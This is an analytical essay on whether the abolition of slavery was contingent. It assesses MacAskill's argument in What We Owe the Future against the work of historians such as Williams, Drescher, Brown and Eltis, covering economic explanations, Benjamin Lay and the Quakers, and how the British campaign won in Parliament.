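# Was the abolition of slavery contingent? MacAskill's historical case that values can be shaped

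## MacAskill's argument and the history it draws on

For most of recorded history, law and custom in much of the world allowed some people to own others. No country recognises that right today, and historians have long disagreed over whether abolition was inevitable. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill discusses this dispute in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, and his book defends longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermism matters little in practice if nobody can affect the distant future, so MacAskill needs cases in which people changed what later generations valued. He gives the abolition of slavery more space than any other case.

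MacAskill's conclusion is guarded. He asks readers to be "open to the striking idea that abolition was a contingent event", meaning that if earlier events had gone differently, it could easily not have happened, or not for a very long time. He then considers whether the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely or whether it depended on one particular campaign, and writes that "both answers have merit" without choosing between them. He does claim that abolition "was not preordained", and that under a different history widespread legal slavery could exist today. This is a fairly weak claim, since an event can be very likely without being preordained.

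### The end of slavery in outline

Slavery was ordinary in many earlier societies and took many forms. In ancient Greece, enslaved people worked in carpentry, metalworking, banking and the civil service. There is clear evidence of slavery in China under the Han dynasty, which began in 202 BC, and it rose and fell under later dynasties until it was finally abolished in 1909. Slavery had died out in England and France by the end of the twelfth century, but both countries later enslaved Africans on a massive scale in their colonies. The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, calls this picture of near-universal slavery one-sided, because many cultures did without it. This correction matters more for claims that the rejection of slavery is a modern discovery than for MacAskill's puzzle, which is why people in a society that profited from slavery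 turned against it.

In 1787 a small group of activists formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade, the shipping of captive Africans to the Americas. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, by the historian Wyman-McCarthy, recounts that within a few years pamphlets and sermons against the trade had spread across Britain, local groups were flooding Parliament with petitions, and people of different classes and churches were boycotting sugar grown by enslaved workers. A conservative backlash to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but the campaign revived in the early nineteenth century, and Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. That law did not free people already enslaved in the colonies. A second law, passed in 1833, gradually freed enslaved people in most of the British Empire.

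Other countries followed slowly. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Ethiopia, where an estimated 20 percent of the population was still enslaved in the 1930s, abolished it only in 1942. Saudi Arabia and Yemen followed in 1962, when Saudi owners still held thousands of people. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1980 but made owning a person a criminal offence only in 2007. MacAskill takes these dates as a sign that even Britain's example and decades of British pressure did not guarantee abolition elsewhere.

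This chronology covers both the antislavery movement, the organised campaign that began in Britain in the 1780s, and the legal abolition of slavery. Wyman-McCarthy points out that the movement's history centres largely on white Britons, many of whom benefited in some way from the slave system, while the history of abolition also includes the enslaved and formerly enslaved people who undermined that system from within. MacAskill concentrates on the movement because he wants to explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s when none had in earlier slave societies. Enslaved people, he notes, resisted throughout history, and the causes of their resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious", a remark he takes from the historian Christopher Leslie Brown.

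Schliesser objects that this choice of subject turns into a claim about causes. MacAskill singles out a Quaker protester and never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln, and Schliesser does not recall any mention of the American Civil War. The objection does little damage to MacAskill's account of the movement, since he also lists "enslaved rebels" among those who brought slavery to an end. It has more force against his account of legal abolition, because slavery in Haiti and in the American South ended through armed conflict. Whether slavery could have lasted to the present depends partly on how many such conflicts would have occurred without a British campaign, and MacAskill gives little help with that question.

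### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill judges the long-term value of an outcome by three quantities. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it exists. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far it depended on the action in question, measured as the share of its duration that the world would otherwise have spent without it. Multiplying the three gives the value that the action added. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, a technical report by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, formalises the scheme. It presents the scheme as a useful heuristic for historical events and long-run choices, and allows that other methods may suit other cases better.

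The book gives an example from each end of the scale. The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not. People hunted the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, to extinction about 12,000 years ago. That extinction was probably not very contingent, because if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would probably have killed them later.

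The definition covers delay as well as outright prevention. Suppose that abolition, once achieved, lasts for *T* years, and that without the antislavery movement it would have come *D* years later and lasted to the same date. Its persistence is *T* and its contingency is *D*/*T*. If its significance is *s*, the movement's contribution is *s* × *T* × *D*/*T*. The total duration cancels out, leaving *s* × *D*. A movement that brought abolition forward by 300 years therefore deserves credit for 300 years without slavery, whether abolition then lasts a thousand years or a million.

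The figure of 300 years comes from the philosopher Michael Plant's review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, in the journal *Utilitas*. Plant suspects that the delay would really have been decades, because in other rights movements many people seem to have reached the same ideas at about the same time. He grants 300 years for the sake of argument and calls it "a magnificent achievement", but notes that it is still very short compared with the million years in the book's subtitle. Plant is right about this by MacAskill's own measure, because the movement's effect reaches into the far future only if, without it, abolition would never have come or would have come so late that something else fixed people's values first.

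MacAskill describes two ways in which a social change can be contingent. A society may be able to settle into any of several stable arrangements, depending on chance or effort. Or there may be only one stable arrangement, which societies take centuries to reach. He illustrates the first possibility by contrasting electricity with neckties. Once someone had the idea of using electricity, its spread was more or less inevitable, because it is so useful everywhere. Neckties also spread around the world, but men could just as easily have ended up wearing something else. Near-universal acceptance therefore doesn't show by itself that a change was inevitable. MacAskill asks whether the ban on slavery, now as widespread as either, is more like electricity or neckties.

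MacAskill concedes that abolition essentially happened once, in a single wave that spread around the globe, so historians have no independent cases to compare and can't test his thesis directly. The thesis is also harder to refute because he counts abolition as contingent if it might have taken another several hundred years. Even someone who believes that moral progress wins in the end can accept that possibility.

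### The argument in steps

MacAskill writes for general readers and does not lay out his reasoning formally, but it comes apart into five claims.

1. Economic change did not make the end of slavery inevitable.
2. Changes in moral attitudes did a significant part of the work.
3. Those moral changes might not have happened, or not for a very long time.
4. The values that guide a civilisation are therefore malleable, and people can shape them.
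5. Values can harden after a malleable period, so it matters enormously which values people hold when that happens.

The first claim contradicts the economic interpretation, which goes back to the historian Eric Williams (1944) and holds that Britain gave up the slave trade and slavery because they no longer served its economic interests. Refuting Williams would not establish the second claim, because wars, revolts or party politics could have caused abolition instead, and these are not moral changes either.

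MacAskill's argument depends mostly on the third claim, for which he relies on Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) presents the British movement as a product of unusual circumstances that might never have arisen. A reader can accept the first two claims without accepting the third. Perhaps moral opinion did end slavery, but would have turned against it anyway once Europeans had begun to talk about equal rights. MacAskill leaves this unsettled because he refuses to choose between liberal ideas and a single campaign as the decisive cause. The choice also affects the practical lesson. If the campaign was decisive, then, as he puts it, "a remarkably small number of people" brought abolition about. If liberal ideas were decisive, abolition was the work of many thousands who pushed opinion in a liberal direction, and any contingency lies further back, in the rise of liberalism itself. A small group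 of reformers today could take much more encouragement from the first explanation than from the second.

The fourth claim generalises from a single case. The fifth adds a theory about timing. MacAskill thinks that ideas and institutions pass through moments of plasticity, in which they can still take several forms, and then become rigid. He compares present-day society to molten glass that is cooling and may soon set. Of the developments that could harden it, he most fears artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. The fifth claim also fills the gap that Plant identified with his arithmetic. A delay of 300 years is brief if values stay open to change throughout, but if they harden during the delay, the better values never arrive, and the original change goes from barely contingent to almost totally contingent.

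### Benjamin Lay and the Quakers

MacAskill attributes the British abolition campaign partly to a fairly small group of Quakers, members of a Protestant movement that began in seventeenth-century England. He is most interested in Benjamin Lay (1682–1759), who stood a little over four feet tall and had worked as a shepherd, a glover and a sailor. Lizka writes in *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Lay and his wife Sarah, a Quaker minister, moved to Barbados in 1718 and opened a shop. Lay whipped several enslaved people who had stolen food from him because they were starving. He felt remorse and then befriended enslaved people, including a barrel maker whose owner whipped his workers every Monday morning. One Sunday evening the barrel maker killed himself to escape the next day's beating. The Lays held meals and prayer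 meetings for enslaved people and spoke against slavery. By the time they left, after about eighteen months, the island's rulers were preparing to banish them.

In 1732 the couple settled in Pennsylvania, where they found that many leading Quakers owned slaves. Lay tried to make this unbearable for them. The historian Healey (2018) lists some of his protests in a review of Marcus Rediker's 2017 biography, *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*. He pretended to kidnap the child of neighbours who kept a child as a slave, so that they would consider how the enslaved child's parents must feel. He smashed his late wife's teacups in the public market on behalf of the people who harvested tea and sugar. At the Quakers' Yearly Meeting of 1738, he prophesied a violent future for Quaker slave owners and drove a sword through a hidden bladder of red pokeberry juice, spattering the people near him with what looked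 like blood. That year Benjamin Franklin printed Lay's book against slaveholding Quakers, and Quaker leaders disowned it in a notice that ran three times in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*.

Opinion among these Quakers turned against slavery. *What We Owe the Future* gives estimates that 70 percent of the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's leaders owned slaves between 1681 and 1705, and 10 percent between 1754 and 1780. In 1758 the Meeting resolved to discipline members who traded in slaves and eventually to expel them. Lay, by then ill, said when he heard the news that he could now die in peace, and he died the following winter. The Quakers did not ban slave ownership until 1776.

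It is hard to say how much of this was Lay's doing. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* of MacAskill, reduces the history to a chain in which Lay convinced some Quakers, they convinced other Americans and Britons, and the British convinced the world. Alexander also calls Lay the first abolitionist, as far as anyone can tell. But Ralph Sandiford had published against slavery in Philadelphia before Lay arrived, and Healey describes Lay as continuing Sandiford's work within a longer tradition, which some scholars trace back to the earliest Quakers. The religious historian Stephen Angell, in *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, another review of the biography, adds that Lay outlived his main opponents and that younger leaders more open to antislavery views took their places. All this makes the Quakers' turn against slavery look less dependent on one man, but it leaves open whether the wider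 turn against slavery depended on the Quakers.

MacAskill calls Lay "the paradigm of a moral entrepreneur", someone who thinks hard about morality, acts on the conclusions and puts up with being taken for a crank. Quakers of the late eighteenth century hung Lay's portrait in their houses, and MacAskill keeps one beside his monitor. He wants readers to be similarly willing to look odd for worrying about farm animals or people who will live thousands of years from now. Wyman-McCarthy finds this lesson more motivational than strategic. That seems fair, since the lesson encourages persistence but offers little guidance on how to win.

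*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, accuses MacAskill of taking Lay's story from Rediker's biography and leaving out its politics. In Rediker's account, Lay's opposition to slavery was part of a wider vision that included a "rejection of the capitalist values of the marketplace". Lay's conduct fits that description well. Rediker told the journalist Lindsay Beyerstein that Lay chose to live outside the growing capitalist economy, making his own clothes and growing his own food. Lay's motives are less clear. Angell accepts that Lay withdrew from the global economy but considers the treatment of Lay's intellectual roots the weakest part of the biography. Lay's own book draws heavily on the Hebrew prophets and the respectable Quaker founders George Fox and William Penn, and Lay thought of himself as an orthodox Quaker. Rediker's label "anti-capitalist" partly describes what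 Lay would have called opposition to covetousness.

The omission does little harm to the argument about contingency, which needs moral conviction to have moved people like Lay. His conviction was still moral, even though it condemned luxury and profit along with slavery. The omission does weaken Lay's role as a model. MacAskill's slogan for reformers, which Schliesser quotes, is "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour", but Lay was deliberately and extremely uncooperative. The Quakers also adopted only part of his programme. They gave up trading in people, and later owning them, but continued to prosper in commerce and banking.

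## Would economic growth have ended slavery anyway?

Lay's protests matter much less if economic growth would have ended slavery without them. The view that it would have can rest on any of three claims. The first is that slavery was no longer profitable by the time Parliament acted, in 1807 against the slave trade and in 1833 against slavery itself. The second is that slavery was still profitable then, but machines would later have made it useless. The third and most ambitious is that growing wealth and education change people's values until they no longer tolerate slavery, however profitable it is. Rejecting one of these claims doesn't require rejecting the others.

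### Had slavery stopped paying?

Eric Williams made the best-known economic case in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that profits from slavery helped finance the Industrial Revolution and that the industrial economy then outgrew the colonies. After American independence, Britain became less committed to protecting West Indian sugar. Free trade gained supporters, and by 1806 the islands were producing more sugar than they could sell. Williams credited the abolitionists with skill and determination but held that they won only because the nation's economic interests had shifted. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) stress that Williams's central claim is about sugar's relative decline. Sugar could earn as much as ever and still lose its political protection once most British income came from elsewhere.

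In *Econocide* (1977), whose title presents abolition as a kind of economic suicide, the historian Seymour Drescher replied to Williams that Britain left the slave trade while its slave economy was growing. British sugar consumption rose by more than a third between 1787 and 1805–06. By then Britain consumed four-fifths as much sugar as the Continent, with less than a tenth of its population. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape report that British ships carried 52 percent of the captives transported between 1791 and 1805, that British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. That last figure is the strongest evidence against Williams, because it contradicts even a relative decline before 1807.

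Most specialists side with Drescher. The essay *Slavery and British Industrialisation* describes a general consensus that Williams's arguments were "more provocative than persuasive". MacAskill asked five leading historians of abolition, including Drescher, whether they agreed with Brown that few historians still hold the economic interpretation, and reports that they broadly did. According to the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, Michael Taylor would say only that "ever fewer" historians hold the economic interpretation explicitly, and Adam Hochschild wanted Williams to keep the credit for showing that slavery's profits helped to fund early industry. But Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, lists books by Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden that reject the conclusions of *Econocide*, and one in which Joseph Inikori judges Williams's main arguments about abolition still sound.

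The case is less clear for 1833. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, Brown agreed that slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados, and that more Britons had come to doubt its usefulness. But it was still flourishing in many other colonies, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it no longer paid. This is good evidence that slavery was still profitable for slaveholders, but weaker evidence against Williams, who was explaining why other Britons stopped protecting them.

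*What We Owe the Past* accuses MacAskill of making a straw man of Williams, and the charge is partly fair. In his main text, MacAskill describes the economic view as the claim that abolition ended an already dying institution, and he replies that slavery was enormously profitable. This reply does not address relative decline, and he summarizes Williams more fully only in the endnotes.

The essay also objects that MacAskill cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn calls *The Making of New World Slavery* "consistent with the strong version of the 'Williams thesis'". This objection confuses Williams's account of what slavery contributed to British industry with his explanation of abolition. Blackburn's book, which ends in 1800, supports the account of British industry. On the cause of abolition, MacAskill mentions Blackburn only when reporting the historian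 David Brion Davis's list of scholars who reject Williams's explanation. Davis had good reason to include Blackburn, who argued in *The Overthrow of Colonial Slavery* (1988) that slavery fell where it became politically untenable, and not for economic reasons.

### What abolition cost Britain

MacAskill also argues that abolition cost Britain too much to have been in its economic interest. He gives three main figures.

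MacAskill says that sugar prices rose by about 50 percent after emancipation, which cost the British public £21 million over seven years. His source is the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that consumers paid 48 percent more in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. Fogel attributes the increase mainly to a fall in sugar output, because many freed people left the plantations to grow food on vacant land. But part of it came from higher sugar duties, which helped pay for compensating slave owners.

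That compensation, MacAskill's second figure, was £20 million, or 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending. The government borrowed £15 million of it and finished repaying the loan only in 2015. Fogel adds the £20 million to the extra cost of sugar and gets a total of over £40 million, which probably counts the money from the higher duties twice. He also treats the cash as only about half of what the owners received. Much of the rest was the labor of the people being freed, who had to serve years of "apprenticeship" to their former owners. The payment partly reflected the owners' power, since the Duke of Wellington had warned that the House of Lords would block any bill the West Indian interest would not accept.

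The third figure needs the most correction. MacAskill writes that "enforcing abolition" cost Britain almost 2 percent of its national income every year from 1807 to 1867. This is Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, but enforcement makes up very little of it:

| Source of loss | Percentage of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
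| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The entries add up to 1.95. The difference from the stated total equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders. Most of the cost is lost business, and any estimate of that depends on a guess about how trade would have grown otherwise. The total also includes the compensation and the higher price of sugar, so MacAskill's three figures overlap.

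His comparison with foreign aid is misleading too. He says the campaign cost several times what Britain now spends on aid, but this compares losses across the whole economy with a government budget. Direct spending on suppression was a far smaller share of national income than the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave on average in untied aid between 1975 and 1996. The effort was still substantial by other measures. About 5,000 British people died, mostly from disease, and according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the campaign occupied over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet at its peak.

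Even after correction, the figures make it hard to argue that Britain as a whole gained from abolition. But the costs are evidence about motives only if people expected them. Kaufmann and Pape give some evidence that they did. In a 1789 petition against the slave trade, 769 Sheffield cutlers said they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament approved the compensation despite forecasts that it would require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. However, abolitionist leaders usually played down the costs of each step, and Britons at first expected other countries to follow them quickly. The costs that built up when those countries did not follow are therefore weak evidence of what Parliament was willing to pay in 1807.

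People can also support a costly policy for reasons other than concern for its beneficiaries. Kaufmann and Pape trace much of the campaign's support to Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Many of them saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system for which God would punish the nation. They were never a majority, but they got their way when the main parties needed their votes. This is compatible with MacAskill's claim that moral attitudes played a significant part in abolition, but much of the moral concern was about saving England from God's punishment.

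MacAskill also argues that if the economic interpretation were correct, Britain would not have needed to suppress the slave trade, because the trade would already have been in decline. This does not follow for Williams, who was writing about Britain's interests and not Brazil's or Cuba's, but it works well against the broader idea that slavery was dying of its own accord. Buyers kept paying for captives until governments stopped them. By MacAskill's figures, traders took more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape's older estimates are lower, averaging 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850, but that is still an enormous trade. Marginal Revolution reports that British naval patrols freed about 150,000 people and reduced the traffic only modestly, and that the big change came when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed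 its own law against the trade in 1850.

### Would machines have made slavery useless?

Brown sees no reason why slavery, without abolition, could not have lasted into the early twentieth century. MacAskill suggests that it could have lasted until today, but evidence about sugar profits in 1807 can't support that claim. Machines have since taken over much of the heavy, repetitive work that planters forced on enslaved people.

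MacAskill accepts that mechanisation might have reduced the proportion of people in slavery, but denies that it would have ended slavery entirely. Machines came late to the crops most closely tied to slavery. For example, mechanised cotton harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, some eighty years after emancipation. Enslaved people had also long worked as domestic servants and in skilled trades, and owners had sexually exploited many of them.

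Brown puts more weight on these other uses. He told 80,000 Hours that the typical slave in human history was a young girl or a child rather than a strong man. Many societies kept slaves as luxuries or as a means of domination. Roman slaves held what would now be considered good government jobs, and Brown can imagine a rich state raising captive boys as soldiers. A modern service economy would offer plenty of work of this kind. He calls it "wishful thinking" to suppose that people would have declined to exploit others in this way if the law had allowed it.

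In *Slavery and Anglo‐American capitalism revisited*, the economic historian Wright (2020) argues that Williams was right about the nineteenth century, because by then industry could do without slavery in the United States as well as in Britain. Cotton is the hardest case for this argument, since textile mills depended on cotton that enslaved people picked. But cotton, unlike sugar, required little fixed capital, and free farmers could grow it efficiently on a small scale. After the Civil War ended slavery, the price of cotton returned to its earlier level, so the mills had never needed slavery to get cheap cotton.

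Even if industry didn't need slavery, it doesn't follow that anyone would have abolished it. A mill owner who would pay the same for cotton without slavery has no reason to defend the institution or attack it. *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* (Wright 2022) describes many northern businesses as complicit, since they routinely dealt with slaveholders and sometimes promoted activities that supported slavery. Planters still wanted their slaves, and it took a war to free them. Wright's argument implies that abolition would have met less resistance from industry than one might expect, but somebody still had to push for it.

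Machines could have weakened the resistance further. Brown borrows a distinction from the classicist Moses Finley between slave societies, whose whole order rests on slavery, and societies with slaves, where slavery is legal but less important. Emancipation was easier in societies with slaves. Widespread use of cotton-picking machines would probably have moved the American South towards being a society with slaves, with fewer owners prepared to fight. So mechanisation could have made abolition much more likely without replacing every enslaved worker, and MacAskill's reply underrates this possibility. Still, societies with slaves existed for centuries without any organised movement to abolish slavery.

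### Do richer societies turn against slavery?

Mechanisation changes what owners can gain from slavery. Economic growth might also change what people find acceptable, and that effect may matter more. The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that how a society gets its energy largely shapes its values. Foragers tend to favour equality. Farming societies depend on hierarchy and often on forced labour, and their members come to see both as natural. Industrial societies that run on fossil fuels do better with mobile, educated workers who can afford to buy what they make, so their members come to value freedom and equality. If Morris is right, the switch to fossil fuels caused much of the change in values that abolitionists were campaigning for.

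The World Values Survey, which has compared attitudes across countries since 1981, seems to support the last step. As countries become richer and better educated, their people tend to move from traditional religious values towards secular ones, and from a focus on survival towards self-expression. This tendency appears in many places, as one would expect if growth itself were the cause.

When 80,000 Hours asked Brown whether he found this argument convincing, he answered "Not at all", though he then allowed that it might hold in some instances. He pointed out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that Rome was both very rich and probably the largest slaveholding society the world had seen. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany were very rich and were conquering and exploiting Africa and South Asia.

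The first two examples are weak evidence against Morris, because he expects farming societies to accept slavery however rich their elites are. Colonialism is a better counterexample, and Nazi Germany is better still. By MacAskill's figures, this industrial and highly educated country used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and at the peak they made up about a quarter of its workforce. Foreign armies ended this forced labour, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted if Germany had won, so a defender of Morris cannot easily dismiss it as a brief exception.

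The survey evidence has a different weakness. Almost every country had abolished slavery by 1981, so the survey cannot show what people in rich countries would think if slavery had stayed legal and respectable. Abolition may also have caused some of the change in values. Brown gives the example of flogging in the Royal Navy, where a sailor could receive 70 or 80 lashes. Britons turned against it partly because they had already turned against whipping on plantations. Brown also traces the nineteenth-century campaign for women's rights directly to the campaign against slavery.

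Brown thinks one economic explanation has some promise. Much of the support for abolition, in Britain and in the northern United States, came from people who were wealthy enough to take part in politics but not wealthy enough to own slaves. Many of them resented slaveholders' power. If economic development enlarges this group and democracy gives it votes, slavery will have many opponents who lose little by ending it. Brown considers the argument crude, and notes that the United States was a republic that allowed slavery, but this is where he would look for a link between economic growth and abolition. He says that "the jury is still out" on how industrialisation and abolition were connected, and that a new generation of scholars should re-examine the question.

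Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. To separate the effect of industry from other local differences, they used underground coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, which helped determine where industry later grew. As industry expanded, parishes with these advantages sent more petitions. On a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester, manufacturers were the largest group among the signatories whose occupations are known, and they tended to sign earlier than others.

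The same pattern appeared in the parliamentary votes of 1833, when members with industrial interests were more likely to support lower compensation for slave owners and better conditions for the people being freed. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests. Industrialists also spoke more often in terms of harm and fairness, even in debates on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka found no evidence that support for free trade significantly influenced the votes, which counts against one of the motives Williams proposed. They conclude that industrialisation gave power to people who had liberal values and little to lose from abolition.

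This gives economic change a larger role than MacAskill does, and it supports the complaint in *What We Owe the Past* that he treats moral and economic causes as largely independent. But it does not show that abolition was inevitable. Among the prominent men whom Figueroa and Fouka studied, being a Quaker was the strongest predictor of membership in the antislavery society, followed by being a manufacturer, and nine of the society's twelve founders were Quakers. The petitions show how industrial towns responded once this group had started a campaign, but not whether those towns would have started one themselves.

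## Could the antislavery movement have failed to arise or to win?

The industrial towns petitioned because a small group in London had asked them to. MacAskill's third claim, that the moral change might never have happened, depends largely on whether moral unease would have led someone to organise such a campaign under a different history. It also depends on whether the campaign would have changed British law and whether abolition would then have spread to the rest of the world. Some of these steps could have failed much more easily than others.

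### From unease to a movement

Unease about slavery was old and common. Brown told 80,000 Hours that late Roman and early medieval lawyers regarded slavery as contrary to nature but accepted it as a human convention. Critics before the eighteenth century usually objected to enslaving particular people. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, defended Native Americans in the sixteenth century but at first recommended replacing them with enslaved Africans, advice he later regretted.

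Brown's *Moral Capital* is about the gap between disliking slavery and acting against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown compares the eighteenth-century attitude to slavery with the modern attitude to meat. Many people know the practice is cruel but carry on because everyone else does. Brown thinks this is the normal human response to a moral problem, so historians need to explain why anyone organised.

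Part of his explanation concerns the Quakers. They had no clergy with the power to silence dissenters, and they distrusted both violence and wealth. But their religion was not enough to make them abolitionists. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10 percent of the population, so Quakers could question slavery without threatening the whole social order. In Barbados, which sugar and slavery dominated, Quakers never became significant abolitionists. Even the Pennsylvania Quakers at first wanted to purify their own society, and wealthy English Quakers refused their request to lobby Parliament.

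The American Revolution changed this. Colonists who objected to British taxes began to appeal to natural rights, and the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet asked in his widely copied pamphlets why enslaved Africans did not have the same rights. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side intended to free anybody, but the quarrel turned slavery from a fact of life into something particular people could be blamed for, which made opposing it a sign of virtue.

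After Britain lost the war, several groups had a use for this kind of virtue. Wyman-McCarthy mentions Quakers, who wanted to strengthen their identity, and Evangelicals, who wanted to make piety fashionable. Opposing the slave trade also let Britons think well of their nation after a humiliating defeat. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties and hoping to make his name, was the first to imagine a national public campaign, and he worked on little else until 1807. Brown considers him the most important person in the English movement.

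On Brown's account, the antislavery movement depended heavily on the American Revolution and much less on any one person. He thinks that without the Revolution, American and Caribbean slaveholders would have stayed in one empire and resisted any interference from London. The colonists had rebelled over the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, so rules about slaves would probably have enraged them. But he doubts that Britons could have gone back to treating slavery as nobody's responsibility after the Revolution. He says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had a movement, though a different one. He also suggests that without the Quakers, Evangelicals might have provided another route to a movement, because they were frustrated by planters who kept enslaved people from hearing the gospel.

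In France, Montesquieu and Condorcet had denounced slavery, but abolitionists lacked the status and opportunities of their English counterparts. Their cause also grew during the French and Haitian revolutions, and people came to associate it with violence. France abolished slavery in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and final abolition came only in 1848. This supports Brown's view that enlightened ideas did not lead to lasting abolition by themselves. The comparison with England is imperfect, though, because the upheaval that discredited French abolitionists also produced the 1794 law.

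### Would changing values have ended slavery anyway?

The strongest rival view, which MacAskill attributes to the historian David Eltis, is that some antislavery movement would have arisen anyway. On this view, once people in north-western Europe believed in equal rights and freedom from coercion, they were under pressure to oppose slavery too, for consistency, and abolition became very likely.

MacAskill says that separate antislavery movements among liberals in different countries would be strong evidence for this, but that the French movement was not separate. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. This is a good reply about organisation, but the British campaigners had already taken some of their arguments from France. Brown considers Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* crucial to much of the antislavery thought outside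 the Quakers.

MacAskill also replies that liberal societies can live with inconsistency for a very long time. The United States conscripted almost two million men for the Vietnam War. From 1901 Mississippi ran Parchman Farm, a profitable prison where inmates picked cotton under threat of whipping, and its worst practices lasted until the 1970s. These examples show that liberal societies accept some forced labour, but accepting the ownership of innocent people and their children is a much bigger inconsistency. The United States before 1865 is a better example, because it kept slavery for almost ninety years after declaring that all men are created equal.

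MacAskill's twentieth-century examples are weaker evidence against Eltis's view. Nazi Germany used forced labour on a huge scale, and the Soviet camps under Stalin held six million people at their peak in 1946, about 8 percent of the working population. MacAskill uses these cases against the more optimistic view that moral progress was bound to end slavery, and they are good evidence against it. But because neither state was liberal, the cases show only that liberal values can lose, and leave open whether those values lead to abolition where they prevail.

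Eltis's own argument differs from the one MacAskill answers. In *Abolition and Identity in the very Long Run*, he puts less weight on liberal principles than on a growing dislike of cruelty, a widening idea of who counted as an insider, and resistance by enslaved people. He has records of 579 revolts and attacks on slave ships and their boats. Almost four-fifths took place between 1726 and 1800, when traders carried off slightly less than half of all captives.

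Some of that concentration comes from better reporting, but Eltis treats the reporting itself as evidence. The shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List* mentioned none of the five revolts known to have occurred on English ships in 1702–04, but by 1742 it often reported such revolts. Eltis adds in *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2024) that the word "slaves" meant English captives in North Africa at the start of the century and Black people in the Americas by its end. Meanwhile, Britons were becoming less tolerant of violence at home. Courts began to try sea captains for brutality towards sailors, and in 1775, twelve years before the London committee was formed, a law stopped Scottish mine owners from binding colliers for life.

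Eltis concludes that the important shift in attitudes happened well before 1776, and he presents this as a disagreement with Brown. The early shift is strong evidence that the public was becoming easier to persuade, but weaker evidence that somebody would have set out to persuade them. By Eltis's own account, seventeenth-century English writers attacked cruelty at home while English merchants built a brutal slave system abroad with almost no public discussion, and for decades newspapers reported slave revolts without any hint of opposition to the trade. Still, Brown has moved somewhat toward Eltis's view. He told *Asterisk* that he now gives more weight to new ideas about law and feeling than he did in *Moral Capital*, the book on which MacAskill relies.

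### Winning in Parliament

The movement won over the public quickly. Most Britons owned no slaves and knew nobody who did, so they lost nothing by signing a petition. Stephen Fuller, the London agent for Jamaica's planters, was astonished that tens of thousands of people were petitioning about a wrong that did not affect them, according to a passage by Hochschild in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*.

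Parliament was much harder to win over, and Brown attributes both of the movement's great victories partly to political changes unrelated to slavery. After the prime minister William Pitt died in 1806, the new ministry included Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, who had long favoured abolishing the slave trade. The ministry lasted only about a year, and abolishing the trade was one of the few things its members achieved together.

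Abolitionists expected slavery to decline steadily once the slave trade ended, but it did not. In *The Interest* (2020), the historian Taylor describes how more than 700,000 people remained enslaved in British colonies while a powerful lobby resisted emancipation. When a new campaign began in 1823, the lobby's allies included the foreign secretary, the home secretary and the Duke of Wellington. Taylor also recounts that some colonists threatened to leave the empire if the government tried to abolish slavery. In 1824, Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

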